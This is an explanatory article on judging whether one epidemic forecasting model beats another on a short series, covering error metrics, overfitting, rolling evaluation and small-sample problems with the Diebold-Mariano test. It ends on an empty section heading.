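# Can a single short epidemic series show that one forecasting model is better than another?

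## What it means for an epidemic forecaster to win out of sample

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths a disease will cause in the coming days, weeks or months. Health agencies use these forecasts to plan beds, staff and public warnings. The forecasts can come from equations for how an infection spreads through a population, statistical models that extend past patterns, or neural networks. To choose among models, researchers usually score them out of sample, meaning on observations not used to fit them, and the model with the lowest error wins.

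Mahmud, Noor and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, ran a typical comparison of three models. They used Malaysia's daily COVID-19 counts from 4 January to 18 September 2021 and set aside everything after 10 August for testing. ARIMA is a classical statistical model that forecasts each value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. LSTM is a neural network for sequences. The hybrid runs ARIMA first, then trains an LSTM on ARIMA's errors. For new cases, the hybrid had a root mean squared error of 1,581.63, against 1,602.76 for ARIMA and 1,831.03 for LSTM. The hybrid's error was 21 cases a day, or 1.3%, lower than ARIMA's, at a time when Malaysia was counting about 20,000 cases a day. Mahmud and colleagues wrote that the comparison "confirms the superiority" of hybrid models in pandemic forecasting.

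The design is common. *Epidemiological characteristics and incidence prediction of varicella from 2014 to 2023*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Chongqing, uses it too, reporting errors over twelve held-out months of 1.52 for an LSTM and 1.91 for a seasonal ARIMA. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Mathematical Models to Analyze Forecasting and Epidemiology*, a 2022 review of COVID-19 work, found that 77% of the selected studies relied on a single split of the data. Some forecasters test less than that. Qi, Nobel and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, found rigorous out-of-sample testing over time in only 3 of 19 population-level forecasting studies.

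### The parts of a comparison

Suppose that weekly deaths from one disease in one country run 20, 30, 50, 70, 90, 120, 130, 120, 100, 80, 50, 40. A sequence of counts like this, for one disease in one place, is a *series*. A researcher fits two models to weeks 1 to 8, the *training history*, and holds back weeks 9 to 12. The end of week 8 is both the *train/test boundary* and the *forecast origin*, the date after which the models receive no data. The *horizon* is the distance from the origin to the target week, so it is one week for the week 9 forecast and four for the week 12 forecast. A *baseline* is a very simple forecast that a model must beat to be worth using. The baseline here repeats the last known value, 120.

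| | Week 9 | Week 10 | Week 11 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Model A | 110 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 102 | 82 | 52 | 64 |
| Baseline | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A *fixed split* divides the series into training and test data at one boundary and forecasts from one origin. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that on a single series this yields only one forecast for each horizon, and that the errors may reflect a pattern peculiar to that period. *Rolling-origin evaluation* moves the origin forward step by step. The researcher forecasts week 9 from the data through week 8, adds week 9 to the data, forecasts week 10, and so on, then averages the errors.

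The two designs can give very different average errors for the same forecaster. With rolling origins, the baseline's one-week-ahead forecasts miss by 20, 20, 30 and 10 deaths, an average of 20. With the fixed split, its forecasts for the same four weeks miss by 20, 40, 70 and 80 deaths, an average of 52.5. Both averages are correct, but the second combines errors from forecasts made one to four weeks ahead.

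As the origin moves, the training history can either grow (an expanding window) or keep its length by dropping the oldest weeks (a rolling window). *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) used a rolling window, refitting each model to the preceding ten weeks at each of 133 weekly origins and scoring its forecasts one to four weeks ahead. With either window, smoothing and normalising have to use only data from before the origin, or information about the test weeks leaks into the fit.

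The choice between a fixed split and a rolling evaluation can also change which model wins. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) tested this on daily air pollution rather than disease. They compared a repeat-the-last-value forecast, a seasonal ARIMA and a tree-based machine learning model, and scored both designs on the same dates. The two designs picked different winners on most horizons at 35.3% of 425 European stations and 31.5% of 365 US stations. The fixed split was harsh, since at the median European station the fit ended about 637 days before scoring began, whereas the rolling models were refitted monthly. The researchers tested whether this gap was the main cause of the disagreement and concluded that it was not. These percentages are specific to their design and to air pollution, and the rate for epidemic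 curves could be higher or lower.

Which model forecasts best can depend on how far ahead it forecasts. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, forecast weekly influenza-like illness in Switzerland. One week ahead, over 213 test weeks, the best method was a count model with separate endemic and epidemic parts. Its root mean squared error was 1,769, against 5,010 for a forecast built from the same calendar week in earlier years. For 30-week forecasts issued each December, the historical forecast did better, with an error of 6,527 against 8,749 for the count model.

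### Measuring the error

Write $y_t$ for the count in week $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of test weeks. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss. For model B:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_t|\hat y_t-y_t| = \frac{2+2+2+24}{4}=7.5$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the misses before averaging, so that one large miss costs more than several small ones:

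$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_t(\hat y_t-y_t)^2}=\sqrt{\frac{4+4+4+576}{4}}\approx 12.1$$

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the observed count:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_t\frac{|\hat y_t-y_t|}{y_t}=\frac{100}{4}\left(\frac{2}{100}+\frac{2}{80}+\frac{2}{50}+\frac{24}{40}\right)\approx 17.1\%$$

| | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.9% |
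| Model B | 7.5 | 12.1 | 17.1% |
| Baseline | 52.5 | 57.7 | 102.5% |

Model B has the lower MAE, but Model A has the lower RMSE and a slightly lower MAPE. The metrics rank the models differently only because of week 12, when B missed by 24. The same split occurs in real comparisons. For deaths in Malaysia, Mahmud and colleagues' hybrid model had a lower RMSE than ARIMA (59.37 against 60.05) but a higher MAE (45.08 against 43.6).

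Each error measure favours a different kind of forecast. If a forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, the mean of that distribution minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. Neither generally minimises expected MAPE, and Held and Meyer warn that the quantity that does is "nonstandard and rather exotic". Under MAPE, a miss of 24 deaths counts as a 60% error in a week with 40 deaths and a 20% error in a week with 120, so the same miss weighs more heavily when fewer people die.

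An error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Model A's MAE is 10 and the baseline's is 52.5, a ratio of 0.19, so A removed about four fifths of the error of a trivial forecast. Mahmud and colleagues included no such baseline, so we can't tell whether their hybrid, with a MAPE of 6.43%, did much better than repeating the previous count would have.

Many epidemic forecasts come as ranges, and for these the usual score is the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from the interval score. A central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$ scores its own width, plus a penalty if the outcome $y$ falls outside:

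$$IS_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac2\alpha\max(y-u,\,0)$$

With a median $m$ and $K$ intervals, the WIS is

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose that model B gave week 12 a median of 64 and an 80% interval from 45 to 85, so $\alpha=0.2$. The outcome, 40, lies 5 below the interval. The interval score is $40+10\times5=90$, and

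$$\text{WIS}=\frac{0.5\times24+0.1\times90}{1.5}=14$$

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. An interval from 40 to 90 would have contained the outcome and scored 11.3. With only a median, the WIS equals the absolute error, which is 24 here. If 64 people had died instead, the wider interval would have scored worse than the narrow one (3.3 against 2.7). The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US platform that collected forecasts from many teams, used a median and eleven intervals. Bracher and colleagues advise examining the scores for each forecast horizon separately, because scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate an average.

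### Two ways to overfit

A model overfits its training history when it reproduces chance features of the past that will not recur. This seems to have happened in Shen, Hu and colleagues' (2026) *Epidemiological patterns and surveillance-based forecasting of severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, which compares forecasts of monthly counts of a tick-borne disease in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) on the 108 training months, at 4.85 against 4.98 for ARIMA. On the 24 test months, its RMSE was 27.68 and ARIMA's was 15.31. ARIMA's error also rose about threefold, partly because yearly cases jumped from 235 to 428 as the test period began.

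Holding data back guards against overfitting. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, describe 202 candidate models for yearly dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces. The model with the lowest error on the fitted data had 14 explanatory variables. When they left out one training year at a time and forecast it from the others, the best model had 5. They then tested two models on later years, and the one with a single variable did better.

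Overfitting to the test data is harder to spot, because every individual forecast can still be out of sample. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes how this usually happens. An analyst tries many predictors on the held-out data and reports only the best. The reported error is then too low, because the analyst chose that predictor partly for its luck on those weeks.

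*4Cast Lab* (2026) shows how large the effect can be, using 59 series from the M4 forecasting competition. At a horizon of 12 months, the best of ten models, picked by test error, beat the benchmark in 68% of the series. A model picked by cross-validation, using only earlier data, beat it in 36%. These are not epidemic series, but picking a model by test error works the same way on any short test set.

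Something similar can happen unintentionally in an epidemic study. Mahmud and colleagues tried several ARIMA settings and kept the one with the lowest errors, and the RMSE they report for that choice, 1,602.76, also appears in the final comparison. Split mining, which means trying several train/test boundaries and reporting the one that favors a model, is another form of the same problem. The EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, accordingly recommend that researchers state how many models they considered at each stage of validation.

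### Three claims in "model A is superior"

A researcher who writes that model A is better than model B may be making any of three claims. The *held-out claim* is that A had lower error on the held-out weeks. The *series claim* is that A would have lower expected error on further weeks of the same series. The *general claim* is that A is better for epidemics of this kind in other places and years.

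Anyone with the forecasts and the counts can check the held-out claim by arithmetic. The *loss differential* is one model's error minus the other's for the same target date. In the invented series, A's absolute error minus B's is 8, 8, 8 and −14. The mean is 2.5, so B has the lower MAE. The series claim and the general claim require inference because they concern errors that nobody has observed.

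A held-out claim can be true while the series claim is false. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. No forecast can be expected to beat repeating the last value, yet over a few weeks some elaborate model may well do so by chance. Significance tests judge whether a lead is larger than chance would readily produce. Mahmud and colleagues ran one and found no significant difference between any of their models for new cases or recoveries, though the hybrid's lead over ARIMA for deaths was significant.

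The series claim also needs a stated length of training history. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, separates tests of predictive ability at the population level from tests of ability in finite samples. The difference matters for short series because a model with the right structure can lose to a cruder one if eight weeks of data give poor estimates of its parameters, but may beat it with three years of data.

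A single series provides only one example to support a general claim that one model is better. Shen and colleagues found that ARIMA forecast much better than an LSTM in Jiangsu, but they cite a study of the same disease in Shandong, another Chinese province, where the LSTM beat a seasonal ARIMA. They suggest that the test periods may partly explain the difference, since Shandong's lasted 12 months, while Jiangsu's lasted 24 and included a sharp change in case numbers. Either study alone could have supported a confident claim about which model suits this disease. Mahmud and colleagues even advise health organisations to consider hybrid models, though they also call for validation on other diseases.

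A held-out win still has some value. Lauer and colleagues argue that a plain comparison of errors can help researchers choose a model for practical use if the forecasts were truly prospective (made before the outcome was known) and the researchers made no other comparisons. They would want a formal test before making a definitive statement.

### Why epidemic series are harder than most

An epidemic series usually contains few waves, even when it covers many weeks. Ten years of weekly influenza counts make about 520 observations but only ten seasons. The four test weeks in the invented series all fall during the decline from a single peak, so a model that always forecasts decline would score well on them. That score would not show how the model performs at the start of the next wave, when forecasts tend to fail. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million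 forecasts. Few teams beat a simple baseline, and skill was lowest when case counts were changing most.

Neighbouring weeks are also strongly correlated. Model A overshot by 10 in each test week, which looks more like one mistake repeated than four separate ones. The *effective number of observations* is the number of independent observations that would give the same information, and for four consecutive weeks of one wave it may be close to one. Rolling origins add many forecasts but less independent information. The wastewater study produced more than 10,000 pairs of forecast and outcome, but many of them cover the same few waves in neighbouring weeks and regions.

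The process behind the counts changes as well. People grow cautious when deaths rise and relax when they fall, and *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) links the repeated waves of COVID-19 to such shifts. A forecast can also prompt a government to act, which makes the forecast wrong. New variants spread differently, and testing changes with them. In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, accuracy was notably worse early in the pandemic and during the Omicron wave, when reporting patterns differed most. School holidays alter contacts, testing and visits to the doctor all at once. New Zealand's 2025 winter peaks fell around these holidays, and *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) could not determine which of these changes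 had affected the counts.

Finally, the latest counts are often incomplete when a forecaster needs them, and agencies revise them later. Lauer and colleagues report that in Thailand only 75% of dengue haemorrhagic fever cases reached the health ministry within ten weeks, so the forecasters there discarded the most recent twelve weeks before fitting. A researcher who uses the finished series years later has complete counts for those weeks.

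## Testing a difference in accuracy with few test weeks

A model's lead on the held-out weeks supports the series claim (that it would also do better on further weeks of the same series) only if the lead is larger than chance would easily produce. Forecasters usually judge this with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The test needs only the errors of two forecasts for the same dates, so it can compare any two models, or even forecasts from a panel of experts. But its theory assumes many test dates, and the comparisons of chickenpox, tick-borne disease and COVID-19 described above had test periods of only 12 months, 24 months and 39 days.

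### How the Diebold-Mariano test works

The researcher first computes the loss differential for each test week. Write $L$ for the chosen error measure, such as absolute or squared error, and $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ for the errors of the baseline and the new model in week $t$:

$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$$

A positive $d_t$ means that the new model's forecast was more accurate that week. The average of $d_t$ over the $T$ test weeks is $\bar d$. Under the null hypothesis, $E(d_t)=0$, the two forecasts have the same expected loss and any nonzero $\bar d$ is due to chance.

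The next step is to work out how far luck alone could push $\bar d$ away from zero. That depends on the *long-run variance*,

$$\sigma^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance of the differentials and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ weeks apart. If the weeks are independent, only $\gamma_0$ remains. If good weeks for the new model tend to come in runs, the covariances are positive and the average is less reliable than the number of weeks suggests. With an estimate $\hat\sigma$, the statistic is

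$$DM=\sqrt T\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the test period is long, $DM$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the researcher rejects the null at the 5% level when $DM$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, treat the test of equal accuracy as a comparison of forecasting methods, including how each method estimates its parameters from a limited training history. On this reading, rejecting equal accuracy for two models fitted to 50 weeks of data does not show that their accuracy would also differ if they were fitted to 150 weeks.

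### An invented example with 20 test weeks

Suppose that a baseline forecasts weekly deaths one week ahead and misses by 100 on average over 20 test weeks. A new model misses by 85. The weekly difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 25. If the weeks are independent, the calculation is short:

$$\bar d=100-85=15,\qquad \frac{25}{\sqrt{20}}=5.59,\qquad DM=\frac{15}{5.59}=2.68$$

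This is well above 1.96, so the new model's lead is significant.

Now suppose that each week's difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the next week's, 0.25 with the week after that, and so on. The variance of the average becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\gamma_0}{T}\left[1+2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac jT\right)\rho^{\,j}\right]$$

With $T=20$ and $\rho=0.5$ the sum is 0.9, so the bracket is 2.8. Dividing the 20 weeks by 2.8 gives the effective number of observations, 7.1, and the statistic shrinks accordingly:

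$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{7.1}}=9.35,\qquad DM=\frac{15}{9.35}=1.60$$

The new model has the same lead on the same number of weeks, and the result is no longer significant.

For an 80% chance of passing 1.96, the expected statistic must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, because a standard normal variable exceeds −0.84 about 80% of the time. That takes $(2.80\times25/15)^2\approx21.8$ independent weeks. In a long series the bracket approaches $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 3 when $\rho=0.5$, so the comparison needs about 65 weeks.

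| Correlation between neighbouring weeks | Effective weeks out of 20 | Statistic | Weeks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.68 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 2.00 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 1.60 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.01 | 196 |

If the correlation is 0.5 and the true lead is 15, a test on 20 weeks has about a 36% chance of giving a significant result. These figures are all optimistic because they are calculated as if the researcher knew the long-run variance and only had to estimate the average.

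### Why neighbouring errors are correlated

Some of the correlation between errors is unavoidable when forecasts are made more than one week ahead. A four-week forecast made at the end of week 8 targets week 12, and one made at the end of week 9 targets week 13. A surprise in week 10, 11 or 12 comes after both forecasts are made, so it enters both errors. If weekly changes in the count are independent and the forecast repeats the last value, each error is the sum of four weekly changes, and neighbouring errors share three of them. The correlation is then 0.75 for errors one week apart, 0.5 for two weeks, 0.25 for three and zero for four.

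More generally, the errors of the best possible $h$-week forecast (under squared error) are correlated only up to $h-1$ weeks apart. Diebold and Mariano used this to simplify the long-run variance, keeping only the covariances that overlap should produce:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

For one-week forecasts the sum disappears and the test uses the ordinary variance, as if the weeks were independent.

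Real forecasts are rarely the best possible, and the baseline's errors may be especially persistent. A forecast that repeats the last value is too low while a wave rises and too high while it falls. Coroneo and Iacone found persistent errors in economic data when they compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel of US forecasters, with a no-change baseline for unemployment in the current quarter over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The correlation from one quarter to the next was 0.70 for the baseline's errors, 0.26 for the survey's errors and 0.67 for the loss differential. The original test, which leaves out this correlation, gave a statistic of 2.83. An estimate that included the covariances gave 1.81.

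### Estimating the variance from a few points

A researcher with 20 weeks does not know that the correlation is 0.5 and has to estimate it from the same 20 numbers. By the usual large-sample formula, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19. An estimate of 0.2 would give about 13.6 effective weeks and a statistic of 2.2, while an estimate of 0.6 would give about 5.5 effective weeks and a statistic of 1.4. Whether the result is significant can therefore depend on noise in the estimated correlation.

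The estimate also tends to be too low. The differentials from the invented series in the previous section were 8, 8, 8 and −14, with a mean of 2.5, so their deviations from the mean are 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 and −16.5. The variance $\hat\gamma_0$ is 90.75, and the three covariances are −7.56, −15.13 and −22.69. Putting all of them into the formula gives

$$90.75-2\,(7.56+15.13+22.69)=0$$

Deviations from a sample's own mean always sum to zero, so using every available lag gives an estimated long-run variance of zero. Using most of the lags gives an estimate close to zero, and this small denominator makes the test statistic large.

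The estimate of the long-run variance can even be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often this happens, using 10,000 simulated comparisons for each setting. At a horizon of six periods, about 20% of the estimates were negative with 16 observations and over 40% with 8, but negative estimates were rare with 64. In a simulation matched to a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts at a horizon of 12 quarters, about a third of the estimates were negative. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test automatically rejects the null hypothesis. In the worst simulated settings, this rule rejected a true null hypothesis almost 50% of the time, when the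 intended rate was 10%.

### Two repairs

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a simple correction that many forecasters now use. It multiplies the original statistic by a factor that depends on the number of test weeks and the horizon:

$$DM^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}\;DM$$

The correction then replaces 1.96 with the critical value of Student's $t$ distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.09 for 20 weeks. At a one-week horizon, multiplying by the factor of 0.97 reduces the invented statistic from 2.68 to 2.61. At a four-week horizon, the factor would be 0.82 and the statistic 2.21.

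This correction keeps the original variance estimate, so it still treats one-week differentials as independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the statistic stays near 2.6 when it should be near 1.6.

The other repair, fixed-smoothing critical values, accounts for noise in the variance estimate. Under the usual theory, the estimate converges to the true variance as the series grows, so researchers treat it as known. Under fixed-smoothing theory, the estimate stays noisy however long the series gets, and the critical value is larger to account for that noise. Coroneo and Iacone adapted two versions to forecast comparison, and researchers have since applied them to forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths.

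- The *fixed-b* version includes covariances up to a chosen bandwidth $M$, with weights that decline in a straight line so that the estimate cannot be negative. The critical value depends on $b=M/T$. At the 5% level it is $1.96+2.97b+0.42b^2-0.53b^3$. Coroneo and Iacone set $M$ to the square root of $T$, rounded down. For 20 weeks that gives $M=4$, $b=0.2$ and a critical value of 2.57.
- The *fixed-m* version splits the differentials into cycles of different lengths and estimates the long-run variance from the $m$ slowest. The statistic follows a $t$ distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With $m$ equal to the cube root of $T$, rounded down, 20 weeks give $m=2$ and a critical value of 2.78.

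Against the fixed-m value, even a statistic of 2.68 would not be significant.

In Coroneo and Iacone's simulations of one-step forecasts, the original test rejected a true null more often as the correlation in the data rose. At a correlation of 0.8, it did so 13% of the time even with 120 observations. The rejection rate of both fixed-smoothing versions stayed near 5% with either 40 or 120 observations. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse preferred the fixed-m version for horizons longer than one period. For one-step forecasts they recommended the 1997 correction, which had clearly more power in small samples. But they simulated independent one-step errors, which epidemic baselines seldom produce.

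### How often the tests go wrong

Shin and Schor (2026) ran the broadest check on these tests in *ForeComp*, which describes a software package for comparing forecasts. They simulated data and compared two forecasts, one that was always zero and one that was the average of the last 25 to 175 values. They first set the parameters so that both forecasts had the same expected squared error, ran each setting 5,000 times, and counted how often each test declared a difference. This rate is the test's *size*, and it should be 5%.

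The table gives the size in percent for the design in which the loss differential stays correlated for a long time. The figures for 25 observations are averages over the four equal-accuracy settings in the paper's appendix. The cosine test, another fixed-smoothing method, estimates the variance from slow cosine waves.

| Test | Observations | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
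| Original | 25 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 34.8 |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 25 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| Fixed-b | 25 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Cosine | 25 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Original | 75 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 75 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Fixed-b | 75 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Cosine | 75 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

With 25 observations and a horizon of 12, the original test found a difference that did not exist in more than a third of the simulations. With 75 observations, it still did so in 16%. The rate was also 15.5% in a second design that should suit the original test because correlation extends only up to $h-1$ periods. Few observations and a long horizon are therefore enough to cause false positives.

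Shin and Schor also showed that the fixed-b test needs its larger critical values to correct the size. When they used the same wide bandwidth but kept the critical value of 1.96, the size at 75 observations was 10% to 12%.

They then made one forecast truly better and measured *power*, the share of simulations in which a test detected the difference. A test that rejects too often would have inflated power, so they first adjusted each critical value to give exactly 5% false rejections. The table shows this size-corrected power in percent, averaged over three settings.

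| Test | Horizon | 25 observations | 75 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 75.1 |
| Original | 12 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 60.6 |
| Fixed-b | 1 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 80.6 |
| Fixed-b | 12 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 62.7 |

The tests' power ranged from about 5% to 13% at 75 observations. At 1,000 observations it was mostly between 60% and 80%, although a test that only compares the averages of two halves of the data stayed below 20%. The fixed-smoothing tests lost essentially no power by being stricter. At 25 observations, every test was about as likely to reject when one forecast was better as when neither was, so a significant result would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

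The power is this low partly because the true gap is small. At horizon 1, the design implies that the better forecast has an expected squared error only about 3% below the other's. But published claims can rest on gaps of this size. On those 39 test days, Mahmud and colleagues' hybrid model had a root mean squared error 1.3% below ARIMA's for new cases in Malaysia, which is a 2.6% gap in squared error.

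### How many weeks a larger gain needs

*Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (Ashley, 2003) is the best guide for larger gains. Ashley simulated a million pairs of error series with equal variance for each setting and recorded how large the ratio of the two sample variances must be to be significant at the 5% level. Because he simulated the exact distribution of the ratio, his thresholds do not reflect the difficulty of estimating the long-run variance.

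A 20% reduction in mean squared error corresponds to a ratio of 1.25. The table shows the ratio that the better model needs.

| Correlation from one period to the next | Correlation between the two models' errors | 20 periods | 40 periods | 80 periods | 160 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
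| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

Ashley concluded that detecting a 20% reduction typically takes more than 100 test observations, and that test periods with far fewer than 40 are unlikely to be adequate. The lower rows require fewer weeks because two models that miss the same surprises have highly correlated errors, and the shared part cancels in the comparison. Two statistical models fitted to the same epidemic curve may well have such correlated errors, and comparing them might then take 40 to 80 weeks. Even so, 20 weeks would be enough to detect only a gain of roughly 30% or more. Adding other places to the comparison helps less than adding as many independent epidemics would, because neighbouring places share waves.

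Ashley also warns that a significant result from a short test period can depend on one extreme error. Two models of the US wheat market differed by 19% in squared error over 16 quarters, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed errors, found this significant at a level between 0.3% and 3%. A plot showed one extreme error in each series, both in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the difference fell to 15% and the median significance level rose to 8%. A single badly forecast peak could likewise make a difference between epidemic models appear significant.

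### Forty quarters, seven tests

Shin and Schor ran seven tests on one real comparison, between the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimate of current-quarter US output growth and a no-change baseline, for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
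| Declining weights, short bandwidth, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Fixed-m | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Averages of five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The three standard tests rejected equal accuracy, but the four corrected ones did not. When Shin and Schor varied the bandwidth of the fixed-b test, it rejected equal accuracy only at the three smallest values. They advise trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the tests disagree like this.

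That advice protects against false claims, but the survey may well have been more accurate. Over the full 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, Coroneo and Iacone's fixed-b and fixed-m statistics for the same kind of forecast were 4.47 and 5.21, both significant at the 5% level. The last 40 quarters could have been different because they include the financial crisis, or the survey's advantage may have persisted and 40 quarters were too few to establish it.

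### What "no significant difference" means

With so little power, a non-significant result mostly reflects the short test period. In the 20-week example with correlated weeks, a 95% interval for the true lead runs from $15-1.96\times9.35$ to $15+1.96\times9.35$, or about −3 to 33 deaths a week. The data are compatible with a new model that is slightly worse than the baseline and with one that removes a third of the baseline's error, so they cannot support the conclusion that "the models performed equally well". Mahmud and colleagues' non-significant results for new cases and recoveries call for the same caution, and an interval for the difference would be more informative than the test alone.

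Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the example, an observed lead has to exceed 18.3 to be significant. If the true lead is 15, every significant study overstates its size. If the true lead is 5, only about 8% of studies reach significance, and all of those report a lead at least 3.6 times its true size. Roughly one in thirteen of them favours the wrong model.

It may be harder to show a significant improvement over a bad baseline than over a good one. When a baseline makes the same mistake for long stretches, the loss differential can drift slowly up and down. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, showed that power falls as this dependence over time grows. They compared a simple statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant prediction of 2% and with a rolling average. Both benchmarks were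 less accurate at short horizons, yet the test did not reject equal accuracy.

If the differentials are too strongly dependent from week to week, the test cannot distinguish a true null hypothesis from a false one and may reject either. Fixed-smoothing critical values do not fully solve this, because the statistic then varies more than they allow for. Coroneo and Iacone suggest first checking the differentials for such strong dependence with a unit root test, but with 20 weeks that test would also have little power.

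The average can also hide differences that change over time, since one model may be better while cases rise and the other while they fall. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that this kind of variation in the mean loss differential inflates the estimated long-run variance. As a result, in large samples the standard test almost never rejects a true null and can miss real differences in average accuracy. An epidemic forecaster would want to know about such a pattern, but one wave provides too little data to distinguish it from chance.

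### The objection that someone has to choose

A health agency that needs a forecast next Monday cannot wait 65 weeks. It has to use some model, so it might as well use the one with the lower error. Costantini and Kunst, in *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, make the statistical case for this view. Two different models almost never have exactly equal expected errors, so the null hypothesis is implausible. Requiring a significant win also gives the simpler model a large advantage. Out-of-sample comparison already works as a model selection rule, they argue, and adding a test makes the more complex model even harder to choose. Their example is the Akaike information criterion, a common selection rule that in large samples behaves like a test at roughly the 14% level. Adding an independent 5% test would bring the combined level to 0.7%. In practice the two decisions are related,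 so the effect is smaller.

In a simulation to test the argument, a virtual forecaster had series of 100 or 200 observations, compared a simple and a more complex model on the second half, then used one of them to forecast the final value. The forecaster followed one of two strategies: choosing the model with the lower error, or keeping the simple model unless the complex one was significantly better.

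The significance rule gave worse forecasts in almost every setting when the simple model was a special case of the complex one and the complex one matched the process that generated the data. When neither model was correct, the rule helped in 34 of 48 settings with 100 observations and in 25 of 48 with 200. In a third experiment, with data from a nonlinear process, it helped about as much as choosing a model by coin toss. So a significance test is a poor general rule for choosing a model, and its value depends on how good the simple model already is.

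Choosing a model takes less evidence than claiming that it is superior. If switching has no drawbacks, an agency in the 20-week example should probably use the new model. Someone who considered every possible difference in accuracy equally likely beforehand would now put the chance that the new model is better at about 95%, even though the result is not significant.

That starting point is generous, because competing models are often close. Suppose that earlier comparisons suggest that true leads are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 5 deaths a week. Combining this with the data, and weighting each source by its precision, gives an expected lead of

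$$15\times\frac{5^2}{5^2+9.35^2}\approx3.3$$

and a chance of about 78% that the new model is better. This is still a reason to prefer it, but a much weaker one than the observed lead of 15 suggests, and it might not justify an expensive system or a forecast that staff find hard to explain. It would not justify telling other agencies that the new model is superior. The agency can also run both models and keep scoring them. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, another 45 weeks would bring it to the 65 that the example requires.

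## Choosing the train/test boundary, the horizon and the winner

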